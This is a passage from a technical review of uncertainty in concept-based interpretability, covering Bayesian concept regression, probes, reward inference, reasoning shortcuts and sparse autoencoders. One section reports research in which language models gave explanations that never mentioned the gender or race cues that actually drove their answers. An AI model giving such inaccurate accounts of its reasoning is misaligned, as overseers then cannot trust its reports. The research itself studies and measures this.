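Most of U-ACE's advantage comes from its prior, since Bayesian regression with a standard prior had distances of 0.39 and 0.40. Some of the gap to the other methods came from their default settings. With a stronger penalty on large weights, O-CBM reached distances of 0.12 and 0.11, though its ranks then moved by 0.46 between collections. The reference itself moved by 0.41, so U-ACE's greater stability may come partly from its prior, which pulls estimates from both collections towards the same values.

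The third test looked for known shortcuts, such as recognising doormats partly by the door. With 2,020 words as candidate concepts, U-ACE ranked a known shortcut among its top ten concepts for 25 of 40 object classes, compared with 22 for Y-CBM and 14 for O-CBM. It ranked one among its top 50 for 36 classes. The test doesn't measure how many of U-ACE's other highly ranked concepts are wrong.

U-ACE did less well on photographs of birds. On average, only 1.34 of its top ten concepts were also in the reference's top ten, compared with 1.68 for TCAV, which had the labelled examples.

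These tests all compare rankings, and none checks whether a 95% interval for a weight contains the right value 95% of the time. Piratla and colleagues did check the error bars on the activations, by comparing them with the error rates of classifiers trained to detect 215 labelled concepts. The similarity was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two other methods of estimating the error bars scored 0.06 and −0.13.

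### Two concepts with the same values

In one of the smaller experiments, a network separated plain red and green images from blue and white ones. The concept list contained only unhelpful concepts such as "red or blue", which includes one colour from each group. Y-CBM gave "red or blue" a weight of −75.4 and "blue or red", which means the same thing, a weight of 21.9. U-ACE gave them weights of 0.1 and 0.

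The linear-Gaussian form explains why such weights are unstable. Suppose the hospital fits a regression of this kind to its readmission network, and the list contains two wordings of the smoking question with the same value $c_i$ on every note $i$. Leaving out the other concepts, the network's logit is

$$w_1 c_i + w_2 c_i + \text{noise} = (w_1 + w_2)\,c_i + \text{noise}$$

Only the sum of the weights affects the data. Call the sum $u = w_1 + w_2$ and the difference $v = w_1 - w_2$. If the weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, then $u$ and $v$ each have a prior variance of $2\tau^2$. Their covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(w_1) - \mathrm{Var}(w_2) = 0$, so they are independent. The posterior therefore splits into two parts:

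$$p(u, v \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(\text{data} \mid u)\,p(u)\; \times\; p(v)$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(u \mid \text{data}) = \frac{1}{\beta\sum_i c_i^2 + 1/(2\tau^2)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v \mid \text{data}) = 2\tau^2$$

As notes accumulate, the variance of the sum $u$ falls towards zero, while the variance of the difference $v$ doesn't change. Each weight is $(u \pm v)/2$, so its variance never falls below $\tau^2/2$.

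For example, let 400 notes mention smoking, let the noise variance be 1 and $\tau$ be 2, and let the estimated sum be 3. The posterior then has these values:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First wording, $w_1$** | 1.5 | 1.41 | −1.3 to 4.3 |
| **Second wording, $w_2$** | 1.5 | 1.41 | −1.3 to 4.3 |
| **Sum** | 3.0 | 0.05 | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| **Difference** | 0 | 2.83 | −5.5 to 5.5 |

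The data leave no doubt that smoking matters, but the intervals for both wordings include zero, so an analyst who looks at the error bars separately will conclude that it may not. Combining the error bars as if the weights were independent gives their sum a standard deviation of 2, which is 40 times too large. The weights have a correlation of almost −1, so if one is above 1.5, the other must be below 1.5 by nearly the same amount. The analyst needs the joint posterior to see this correlation, which is in the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$.

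The same problem affects U-ACE's ranking, which scores each concept by its mean weight divided by the standard deviation. If the list contains only one wording, that wording scores about 60. After the analyst adds the second wording, each scores about 1.1. A minor concept with a mean weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 4, and would rank above both. Long lists easily contain such pairs. For example, the known shortcuts in the test with 2,020 words include both "tree" and "trees".

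If the two prior variances differ, the posterior means differ too. With prior variances of 4 and 1, the sum of 3 splits into about 2.4 and 0.6, although the data favour neither wording. U-ACE sets its prior variances according to how well the classifier encodes each concept, so a ranking between two such concepts can come entirely from the prior.

When concepts are correlated but not identical, data still reduce uncertainty about the difference between their weights, but more slowly than uncertainty about the sum. If the concepts' activations have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the data contain $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times as much information about the sum as about the difference. For smoking and alcohol, whose correlation is 0.83, this ratio is about 11.

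### Too few examples, or a fuzzy concept

U-ACE uses a single angle, $\alpha_k$, to summarise how well a network encodes a concept. The angle can be large because the probe dataset has few clear examples of the concept, or because the network does not separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it. A standard probe's output is ambiguous in the same way. If the probe gives a note a 50% chance of mentioning smoking, its training data may contain too few similar notes, or it may contain many, half of which mention smoking.

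Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, illustrate the difference with olives. About 60% of people say an olive is a fruit, and asking more people won't change that, because the category is fuzzy. Someone who sees an olive in a martini glass and learns that it is a "blicket" may be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is also a blicket, but a few more examples would settle the question.

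Their method replaces the single probe with a probability distribution over probes. Each possible probe $g$ maps an activation vector $a$ to the probability that the concept is present, and the method writes it as

$$g(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f(a)}}$$

where $f$ follows a Gaussian process. This is a distribution over functions under which the values at any group of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The correlation between two inputs depends on the angle between their activation vectors, so a labelled example changes the prediction most for inputs that the network represents similarly. The posterior again has an exact formula, and the method reports three numbers for each input:

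- The judged probability is the average of $g(a)$ over the posterior.
- Episteme is the negative entropy of the distribution of $g(a)$. It is high when the posterior confines $g(a)$ to a narrow range.
- Alea is the average of $-g\ln g - (1-g)\ln(1-g)$, the uncertainty about the label that would remain if $g(a)$ were known. Its maximum is 0.69, for a 50% chance.

With the prior that Wang and colleagues use in their tests, an input has a judged probability of 0.5, an episteme of about 0.05 and an alea of about 0.44 before the probe receives any examples. If many examples with mixed labels then confine $g(a)$ to between 0.4 and 0.6, the judged probability stays at 0.5, but episteme rises to about 1.6 and alea to 0.69. Alea means little while episteme is low, because it then mostly reflects the prior.

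For the olive as a fruit, the method gave a judged probability of 57%, an episteme of 2.3 and an alea of 0.63. For the olive on the tree as a blicket, it gave 91%, 0.49 and 0.22. In another example, which used the image model CoCa, the method had one photograph of a rabbit as a positive example and gave a second rabbit a judged probability of 96%. Adding a dog as a negative example reduced this to 60%, because CoCa represents rabbits and dogs similarly.

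Wang and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated images of coloured shapes. They changed a set share of the positive labels to negative, so they knew the true label probabilities. The Gaussian process probes' judged probabilities followed these more closely than those from an ensemble of 100 ordinary probes, whatever the number of examples. When the true probability was 0.5, the ensemble gave extreme probabilities once it had eight or more examples, while the Gaussian process probes' probabilities centred on 0.5.

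The fuzziness in this test came from the labels, not the network. High alea means that inputs with similar activations have different labels. This can happen because the concept is vague, the labellers made mistakes, or the network ignores the distinction. A reader can usually tell whether a note mentions smoking, so if alea is still high after the probe has seen many notes, the network probably doesn't encode smoking in a form that the probe can read.

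Low alea doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Wang and colleagues trained one network to recognise only shape and size, but their probes easily detected colour in it. They suggest that the network needed colour to separate objects from the background. Probing alone can't confirm this, but changing the colours and observing the output could.

### Editing one concept at a time

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used such changes to test whether language models explain their own answers truthfully. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job and chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

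The full method has four steps.

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as what the people are doing and how wealthy they are.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question to change one concept, either by removing it or by replacing its value.
3. The model under study answers the original and each edited version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. GPT-4o reads the explanations of the original answers and records which concepts they present as reasons.

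The effect of a concept $C$ on the answer $Y$ to question $x$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers after an edit and the answers before it:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_m)\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_M$ are the edited questions. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of each distribution, so Matton and colleagues estimate all the effects together in a Bayesian hierarchical model. For each edit, the log odds of an answer relative to a baseline answer are $\alpha + \beta I$, where $I$ is 1 for the edited question and 0 for the original. The coefficients $\beta$ for all concepts in a category, such as identity, share a normal prior with mean 0 and an unknown spread $\sigma_K$, which the model learns from all the questions. The mean is 0 because gender, for example, could favour one answer in one question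 and a different answer in the next. What the concepts in a category share is the typical size of their effects.

This pooling shrinks effects that look large by chance. Suppose one edit has an estimated coefficient of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.4. If the spread in its category is 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.16, because similar edits have had little effect. If the spread is 1, the estimate falls only to 0.69.

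Faithfulness is the correlation between the concepts' actual effects and how often the explanations cite them. A second hierarchical model estimates it for each question and for the whole dataset. Matton and colleagues studied three older language models, using 30 questions designed to provoke social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the correlations with 90% credible intervals.

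| | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but the results for single concepts are more informative. In one question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets and a White woman asks about prices, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o chose the woman 8% of the time and mostly declined to answer. After an edit removed race and gender, it chose the person asking about prices 95% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned identity as a reason. Matton and colleagues interpret this as a hidden effect of safety training, which discourages answers to questions that mention social groups. GPT-4o also showed bias, choosing the person asking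 about prices more than three times as often when an edit made that person a Black man.

One medical question was about a young woman with anorexia who had collapsed during cheerleading practice. Removing the statement that she was alert and oriented had the largest effect on Claude's answer, 0.32, and changed its preferred treatment from cognitive behavioural therapy to in-patient care. Claude's explanations all cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and never mentioned that she was alert and oriented.

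As a check, Matton and colleagues looked at five questions whose answers were stated in the text, such as who stayed in the car. Explanations should be accurate for these questions, and all three models scored 0.95.

The credible intervals account for randomness in the answers but not for errors in the edits. Matton and colleagues examined 50 edited questions from each dataset and found faults in 6% of the social bias questions and 10% of the medical ones. In the question about drugs, GPT-4o was supposed to change only race but also changed gender, so the measured effect is that of changing both.

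### When an edit separates correlated concepts

Even a few edited notes can help separate smoking from the "lifestyle" heading that always accompanies it. With 400 ordinary notes and the same assumptions as before, the difference between the two weights has a standard deviation of 2.83. Ten edited notes that mention smoking but have no heading reduce it to 0.62. Editing can't separate two wordings of the same question, such as "Does the patient smoke?" and "Is the patient a smoker?", because both have the same answer in every note.

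The edit must also change what the model can infer. Removing the word "anorexic" from the question about the cheerleader had an effect of at most 0.07 on any of the three models. Matton and colleagues suspect that the models could still infer the disorder, since the patient refused meals and insisted she was fat. Replacing a value is usually safer than removing it. A model may infer a person's deleted race from their name, but it will probably use a different race if the edit states one.

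Editing single concepts can still miss concepts that substitute for each other. Suppose a network predicts an 80% chance of readmission if a patient's note mentions smoking, alcohol or both, and 20% if it mentions neither. If a note mentions both, removing only one doesn't change the prediction. An analyst who only removes one concept at a time will conclude that the network uses neither, but removing both lowers the prediction by 60 percentage points. Matton and colleagues plan to add joint edits of this kind.

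### Inferring a reward function

Edits show how a model responds to particular concepts. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead try to infer the overall objective behind a model's outputs. They assume that training taught the model to produce text with a high reward, and that the reward of an output $o$ is a weighted sum of features, $R(o) = \theta^{\top}\phi(o)$. The features $\phi(o)$ are averages of a language model's internal activations rather than named concepts.

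To have a known answer, they trained models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt they collected one output from the trained model, $o^+$, and one from the model before that training, $o^-$. They treat each pair as a preference for the first output, with probability

$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^{\top}[\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-)]\big)$$

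where $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. The weights have independent normal priors. Bou and colleagues divide the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

Many reward functions can explain the same outputs. Bou and colleagues say that the variance of the posterior directly measures this non-identifiability. They summarise this variance with the log determinant of the posterior covariance matrix, which fell in every round, and conclude that the ambiguity was disappearing.

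The example with two identical concepts contradicts this. The log-determinant for the two weights is 2.8 under the prior, −5.3 with 400 notes and −9.9 with 40,000. It can fall without limit because the data make the sum of the weights more and more certain, even though the difference between them stays as uncertain as it was under the prior. A falling log-determinant therefore shows that the data have reduced uncertainty about some combination of the weights, but not necessarily about every combination.

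Their approximation makes the problem worse. They assume that the weights are independent in the posterior, which ignores the covariances between them. For the two identical concepts, the best approximation of this kind gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1.41. The difference between the two weights then appears to have a standard deviation of 0.07, when the correct value is 2.83. With enough data, this method will give a standard deviation near zero for a quantity about which the data contain no information.

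In one comparison, five rounds gave a log-determinant of −897 and a single round gave −196, although both predicted preferences about equally well (75% and 76% correct). Bou and colleagues take this as evidence that the rounds improve identifiability. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in five parts or all at once. If both used the same pairs, the gap must come from the approximation or its optimisation. If the single round used fewer pairs, the gap may come only from the extra data.

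They also report that the reward becomes more identifiable in larger models, because the log-determinant was −897 for Llama-3.2-1B and −1,285 for Llama-3.1-8B. But the larger model also has more activations per layer (4,096, compared with 2,048). If the features are all the activations in a layer, the typical variance of a single weight is about 0.73 in the larger model and 0.65 in the smaller one, so the larger model's weights are less certain.

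The variance was more useful for flagging unusual inputs. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward detected the resulting outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with at most 0.58 for the toxicity classifier's own score. They also found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and an output's distance from the training data. This correlation is partly expected, because for a linear reward the variance is $\phi(o)^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi(o)$, which by construction grows with distance from the centre of the data.

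Finally, they used the inferred reward to train the original model. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which are not toxic but make no sense. With rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward, and the text remained fluent. The average of the later posteriors therefore works as a training signal, but several different rewards could pass the same test, so the inferred reward may not be the right one.

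### Choosing the most informative input

A direct way to narrow a wide posterior is to query the network where the posterior is widest. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) derives a rule for choosing these queries. Its method, EAGLE, explains a single prediction by making altered copies of the input, called perturbations, and fitting a Bayesian linear regression to the network's outputs on them, with more weight on copies that resemble the original. Older methods mostly choose the copies at random, so two runs can explain the same prediction differently.

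EAGLE chooses the copy with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in the entropy of the posterior over the weights. For the linear model, Chugh and colleagues prove that this means choosing the copy $z$ that maximises

$$\pi(z)\; z^{\top} V z$$

where $\pi(z)$ measures how similar the copy is to the original and $V$ is the posterior covariance of the weights, up to a constant. The second factor, $z^{\top}Vz$, is large when the current posterior is unsure what the network will output for $z$. BayesLIME, an earlier method, also looked for uncertain predictions but ignored similarity when it chose between copies.

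The rule finds the right edit for smoking and the lifestyle heading. For another note with both concepts, the uncertain quantity is the sum of the two weights, which has a variance of 0.0025. For a note with smoking and no heading, it is the smoking weight alone, which has a variance of 2. The edited note therefore scores 800 times higher if the two notes are equally similar to the original, and 400 times higher if it is half as similar as the other. This works only with the full covariance matrix. Under the Alignment Auditor's independence assumption, both weights would appear to have little uncertainty, and the edited note would score lower than the note with both concepts.

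In this linear model, $V$ depends on the inputs and not on the network's outputs, so an analyst could plan a series of edits before running any. Additional queries quickly become less useful. Chugh and colleagues prove that the scores of the first $t$ chosen copies add up to at most $2d\ln(1 + t/d)$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, the limit is about 48 after 100 queries and 92 after 1,000.

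Chugh and colleagues report that EAGLE's explanations vary less between runs than those of four other methods, both on images and on tables of personal and scientific data. The team changed input features rather than named concepts. To apply the rule to concepts, an analyst would need edited inputs, such as the rewritten questions that Matton and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o. The rule can only choose from the available edits, and it relies on a linear model. If smoking and alcohol substitute for each other in the network, as in the example where removing just one changes nothing, the fitted weights will be misleading however well the analyst chooses the notes.

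## Networks for which several concept accounts fit equally well

A driving network receives dashcam images and decides whether the car should stop. It first detects three concepts (green lights, red lights and pedestrians), then applies a fixed rule that the car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If the network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should, so training on the correct actions never penalises the mistake.

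*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) calls this a reasoning shortcut. It becomes dangerous when someone uses the same concepts with a different rule. If the new rule lets an ambulance pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will also drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

Here the training images are labelled with the right action but not with concepts, so the function named "red light" can be any function that leads to the right actions. The competing explanations therefore differ in what "red light" means, whereas in the hospital examples the meaning of "smoking" was settled and the question was whether smoking explained the outcome.

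### Three ways to read a 2

Marconato and colleagues study neuro-symbolic models, which combine a neural network that detects concepts with logical rules written by people. In one of their tests, one can list every account that fits. A network receives two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and learns only from their sum. The four pairs in the training data are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

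The sums 0 and 1 determine how the network reads a 0 and a 1. Its readings of the other digits are less certain. If it reads a 2 as $a$, it must read a 3 as $5 - a$ and a 4 as $6 - a$. All three readings are between 0 and 4 when $a$ is 2, 3 or 4.

| Digit in the image | Intended reading | Shortcut with $a = 3$ | Shortcut with $a = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
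| **4** | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Testing a new pair can distinguish these accounts, although more images of the same four pairs can't. For a 1 and a 3, the accounts predict sums of 4, 3 and 2.

The three kinds of neuro-symbolic model in the test got at least 90% of the trained sums right, but misread many digits with high confidence. Their confidence in the sums was well calibrated, so it did not reveal the misread digits.

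### An ensemble that learns to disagree

BEARS trains several networks, one after another, and rewards each new one for detecting different concepts from the others. Network $t$ maximises

$$\log p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(C \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(C \mid x)\Big) + \gamma_2\, H\big(p_t(C \mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new network's concept probabilities and the ensemble's average. For a second network, it reaches its maximum of 0.69 when each of the two networks assigns all its probability to a different reading. The third term, the entropy $H$, rewards uncertainty within a single network. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ weight disagreement and uncertainty relative to accuracy.

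The ensemble's probability for a concept is the average of its members' probabilities. If one member calls both pedestrians and red lights "red light", and another calls both "pedestrian", the average is 50% for each name. Both members recognise green lights, so the average for "green light" stays near 100% when one is present. A user can see from these averages which concepts to distrust.

To test this, Marconato and colleagues grouped the concept predictions by assigned probability, compared each group's average probability with the share of its predictions that were correct, and averaged the gaps. This average is called the expected calibration error, and is ideally 0%. The table gives the results for one of the three model types. The driving test used real dashcam images with 21 concepts.

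| Method | Trained sums | New sums | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single network** | 69% | 87% | 84% |
| **Random deactivation of neurons** | 69% | 86% | 83% |
| **Laplace approximation** | 65% | 82% | 85% |
| **Probabilistic concept bottleneck** | 64% | 80% | 68% |
| **Standard deep ensemble** | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| **BEARS** | 37% | 38% | 58% |

The Laplace approximation did poorly because its bell curve is centred on one trained network and covers only small variations on that network's account. The other accounts correspond to very different weights, and the true posterior has a separate peak near each one. Any Bayesian approximation that covers only one of these peaks gives one explanation high confidence even when others fit just as well.

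BEARS still has large errors, and some would remain even with ideal weights. If an ensemble gives each of the three readings of a 2 a probability of about one third, its top choice is right for every 2 or for none, so its accuracy on 2s can't match its confidence. BEARS was also uncertain about every digit except 0, although the training sums determine 1 as well. The reward for disagreement may therefore have created uncertainty that the data don't justify.

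Even imperfect uncertainty estimates can help identify which concepts are worth labelling. In another test, a network was used to classify whether images of coloured shapes followed the same pattern, such as "all the same colour". Marconato and colleagues started with labels for ten red squares, then added labels for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 more labels. It levelled off at around 75% when they used a single network's uncertainty or chose objects at random.

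### Maximum entropy and the posterior

Marconato and colleagues describe BEARS as a form of Bayesian inference. If the prior gives some probability to every shortcut, and the likelihood is close to zero for any network that makes mistakes, the posterior covers only accounts that fit almost perfectly. BEARS searches for the same accounts but weights them differently than the posterior does.

When accounts fit equally well, a posterior divides the probability between them according to the prior. BEARS is instead designed to combine them so that the concept predictions are as uncertain as possible. Suppose three accounts of the driving network fit equally well. In two of them, the network labels pedestrians "red light", and these two differ only in how it labels cyclists. In the third, it labels pedestrians "pedestrian". With equal priors, the posterior probability that the network labels pedestrians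 "red light" is two thirds. Uncertainty about pedestrians is greatest when this probability is one half, so a method that maximises it would give the third account as much weight as the other two together.

The two approaches agree in the digit test if the three accounts have equal priors, because each account reads a 2, a 3 and a 4 differently from the others. But if an analyst had reason to consider the intended reading nine times as probable as each shortcut, its posterior probability would stay at 9/11, or 82%, while maximum entropy would still give it one third.

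The weights also depend on tuning. Marconato and colleagues found that when the rewards for disagreement are too small, all the networks converge on one shortcut, and when they are too large, the networks may fit the data less well. They searched for settings that gave low classification error and high diversity. A 50% probability from BEARS is therefore good evidence that the training data leave a concept's meaning open, but it does not mean the two readings are equally probable.

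### Equally accurate models

The ten bottleneck models that recognise beavers in different ways come from a larger collection called the Rashomon set, which contains every model that is nearly as good as a reference model. Feng and colleagues, a different team from the designers of BC-LLM, define it by

$$L(f, g) \le L(f_{\text{ref}}, g_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon$$

where $g$ predicts the concepts, $f$ predicts the label from them, and $L$ adds the error rates for labels and concepts. The beaver models' margin of about 1.5 percentage points on each corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.03$.

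The full set is far too large to compute, so Feng and colleagues look for a small, varied sample of it, which they call a Rashomon slice. The models share one pretrained image network with fixed weights, and each adds its own small trainable modules. Training reduces the errors of whichever model is currently worst and penalises models for making similar concept predictions. On photographs of 200 bird species, pooling each model's ten most important concepts gave 63 different concepts, compared with 51 for models that differed only in their random starting values. On images of skin lesions, the totals were 57 and 36.

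Unlike the driving network, these models learned from concept labels, which largely determine what "stripes" means. The models differ mainly in which concepts they rely on.

The models in a Rashomon set are all good enough to use, but they can have very different posterior probabilities of having generated the data. Suppose that, in a task with two classes, one model is right about 900 of 1,000 images and another about 885, and both always assign 90% probability to the class they predict. Each of the second model's 15 extra errors multiplies the odds against it by 9. With equal priors, the posterior odds against it are $9^{15}$ to 1, or about 200 trillion to 1. The two models are therefore not observationally equivalent, even though their accuracies differ by only 1.5 percentage points.

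When the models in the slice don't agree strongly enough about an image, Feng and colleagues' system asks an expert whether a particular concept is present. It then gives more weight to the models whose predictions match the answer, which resembles a Bayesian update. For one type of skin lesion, the system made more predictions, asked fewer questions and was more often right than a similar system based on a single model.

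The choice of model can also have consequences that accuracy doesn't measure. In one test on photographs of faces, ten models had similar accuracy, but a measure of unfairness between groups ranged from 0.001 to 0.059. A developer could choose the fairest model without losing accuracy, but could also choose the model whose concepts look most respectable and present it as the explanation of the data. Feng and colleagues warn about this cherry-picking and suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance or reporting the whole slice.

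### Recovering concepts without labels

Some methods search a network's activations for directions that might correspond to concepts, without using concept labels or a fixed rule. A person names the directions afterwards. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) ask when such a method is certain to find the properties that generated the images.

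The properties of an image are called components here, and their values form a list $z$. The network turns the image into a list of numbers $e$, which is assumed to equal $Dz$ for some unknown invertible matrix $D$. A method for recovering the components has to find a matrix $M$ such that $Me$ gives their values, possibly in a different order and on different scales.

Without further assumptions, an analyst cannot tell from a network's activations which concepts it encodes, because mixtures of those concepts describe the activations equally well. For example, if a network encodes a bird's height and weight, the analyst could just as well describe it as encoding their sum and difference.

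Two classical methods choose between these descriptions by assuming that the true components are unrelated. Principal component analysis (PCA) recovers the components if they are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie along perpendicular directions in the network. Independent component analysis (ICA) allows any directions, but the components must be fully independent and at most one can have a normal distribution.

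The condition on normal distributions is necessary because of a symmetry. If height and weight were independent and normal with equal variances, their sum and difference would also be independent and normal, so the two descriptions could not be told apart. If height and weight were instead independent and uniform, their sum could reach its maximum only when both were at their maximum, which would fix the difference. This dependence would show that the sum and difference are mixtures.

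Taller birds tend to be heavier, so the true components are correlated. A method that requires uncorrelated components therefore cannot return them. If height and weight have equal variances, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, by the same calculation as for the weights of the two smoking questions. PCA would then return "overall size" and "thinness" instead of height and weight. Data from more birds would make the estimates of these two components more precise, but would not recover height and weight.

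Leemann and colleagues replace the assumption about how components are distributed with one about how they affect images. Their method, disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA), relies on the assumption that small changes to different components affect different pixels. For example, a bird's wing colour affects only the wings and its head colour only the head. A mixture of the two would affect both regions, so the method searches for directions that respond to separate sets of pixels. Leemann and colleagues prove that DMA recovers the components however strongly they are correlated, as long as the network encodes them linearly and does not respond to image changes that no component could cause.

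Their other method, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), allows effects to overlap if their gradients are perpendicular. This covers more kinds of images but can leave ties between accounts. Suppose one component brightens the left half of the sky and another the right half, with gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their sum and difference have gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are also perpendicular, so they pass the same test. The tie breaks if the relative strength of the effects varies between images. In an image where the left gradient is twice as large, the mixtures have gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, whose dot product is $4 - 1 = 3$, so they fail the test. The proof therefore requires at least two images in which the relative strengths differ.

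Leemann and colleagues tested these methods on computer-generated images, using a score that is 1 when each direction matches exactly one component. On simple images that met the conditions of only one of their two methods, that method scored 1 and the other failed. They also tested a classifier trained on images of coloured shapes, whose components don't meet the conditions exactly. When the components were uncorrelated, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37. When two components were strongly correlated, ICA scored 0.31 and DMA 0.39, so DMA was less affected by correlation but still far from recovering the components.

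The assumptions in these proofs act like a prior because they single out one of the many descriptions that fit. An analyst can partly check them by testing whether any directions have separate effects. If none do, the disjoint mechanism assumption is false. Even if some do, the network may not meet the proof's other conditions.

### Increasing the correlation between known concepts

Sparse autoencoders are now a common tool for finding concepts in language models without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

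$$z = s\big(W(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b'$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, called features, and the code $z$ gives the strength of each one. The function $s$ sets all but a few of these strengths to zero. The dictionary usually has many more features than $x$ has entries. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature and try to name it.

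Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether such methods can separate concepts that often occur together. They generated 382,459 training sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area were known. They then raised the correlation between positive sentiment and science step by step by repeating sentences that had both. For each concept, they measured how closely the best-matching feature followed it.

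Probes, which learn from concept labels, scored steadily up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse, but remained the best method up to 0.9. SpADE, a type of sparse autoencoder, was also steady up to 0.5. Another type, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, was steady even at a correlation of 1. The pairs contain information that single sentences don't.

When the correlation between two concepts is below 1, the data probably contain enough evidence to tell them apart. If each concept appears in half the sentences and their correlation is 0.9, they still differ in 5% of sentences, or about 19,000 in a dataset of this size. By the earlier calculations, a handful of these sentences can be enough to choose between two named concepts with strong effects. But the methods in this test have to learn the concepts as well as compare them, and they are trained for overall accuracy,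 which the rare exceptions affect little.

The sparse autoencoders also split concepts across features. Most features responded to only one concept, but predicting a concept as well as possible generally required about ten features. A ranking of individual features would therefore understate the importance of a split concept, as happened with the four wordings of the smoking question.

Mueller and colleagues then amplified the best feature for each concept and measured what changed in the model's final layer. They divided the change in the intended concept by the total change in all unrelated concepts. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the language model, the type of autoencoder and the correlation in its training data. The side effects were therefore larger in total than the intended effect, even for features that had seemed to represent one concept. Amplifying two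 features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects.

### Stable features and true features

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations may learn different features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) examines when independent training runs will agree. It calls an autoencoder nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, any two runs would produce approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the features.

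Matching dictionaries are not enough. Suppose every run learns three features: smoking, $(1, 0)$, alcohol, $(0, 1)$, and substance use, $(1, 1)$. The activation $(2, 1)$ then has at least two exact descriptions:

$$(2, 1) = 2 \times \text{smoking} + 1 \times \text{alcohol} = 1 \times \text{smoking} + 1 \times \text{substance use}$$

Each uses two features, so a preference for short descriptions doesn't help choose between them. The alcohol feature might be active for this note in one run and inactive in another, although the two runs have identical dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any encoder that uses all the features has an alternative that reconstructs the activations equally accurately but activates different features on some inputs.

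They also give conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly identifiable. The autoencoder must reconstruct the activations accurately, the data must cover the possible activations densely, and no two features may always occur together. The last condition excludes cases like smoking and the lifestyle heading that always accompanied it.

The remaining condition excludes dictionaries like the one with substance use. For any code $z'$ that uses features from two observed codes, the reconstruction must have nearly the same length as the code itself:

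$$(1 - \delta)\,\|z'\|^2 \le \|Dz'\|^2 \le (1 + \delta)\,\|z'\|^2$$

where $\delta$ is small. In the example, smoking plus alcohol minus substance use gives $(1, 0) + (0, 1) - (1, 1) = (0, 0)$. The code has a squared length of 3 and its reconstruction has a length of 0, so the condition fails. Nelson and colleagues modified a standard autoencoder with these conditions in mind, for example by allowing negative strengths. Their versions reconstructed activations more accurately and were more stable between runs.

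Stability is necessary for finding the true concepts, but a stable method can still be wrong. Nelson and colleagues measure agreement between runs because researchers can observe it without knowing the true concepts. In the height and weight example, PCA would return overall size and thinness every time because it always makes the same false assumption. Features can also seem interpretable in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research in which sparse autoencoders found such features in language models with random weights.

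### Questions, explanations and errors

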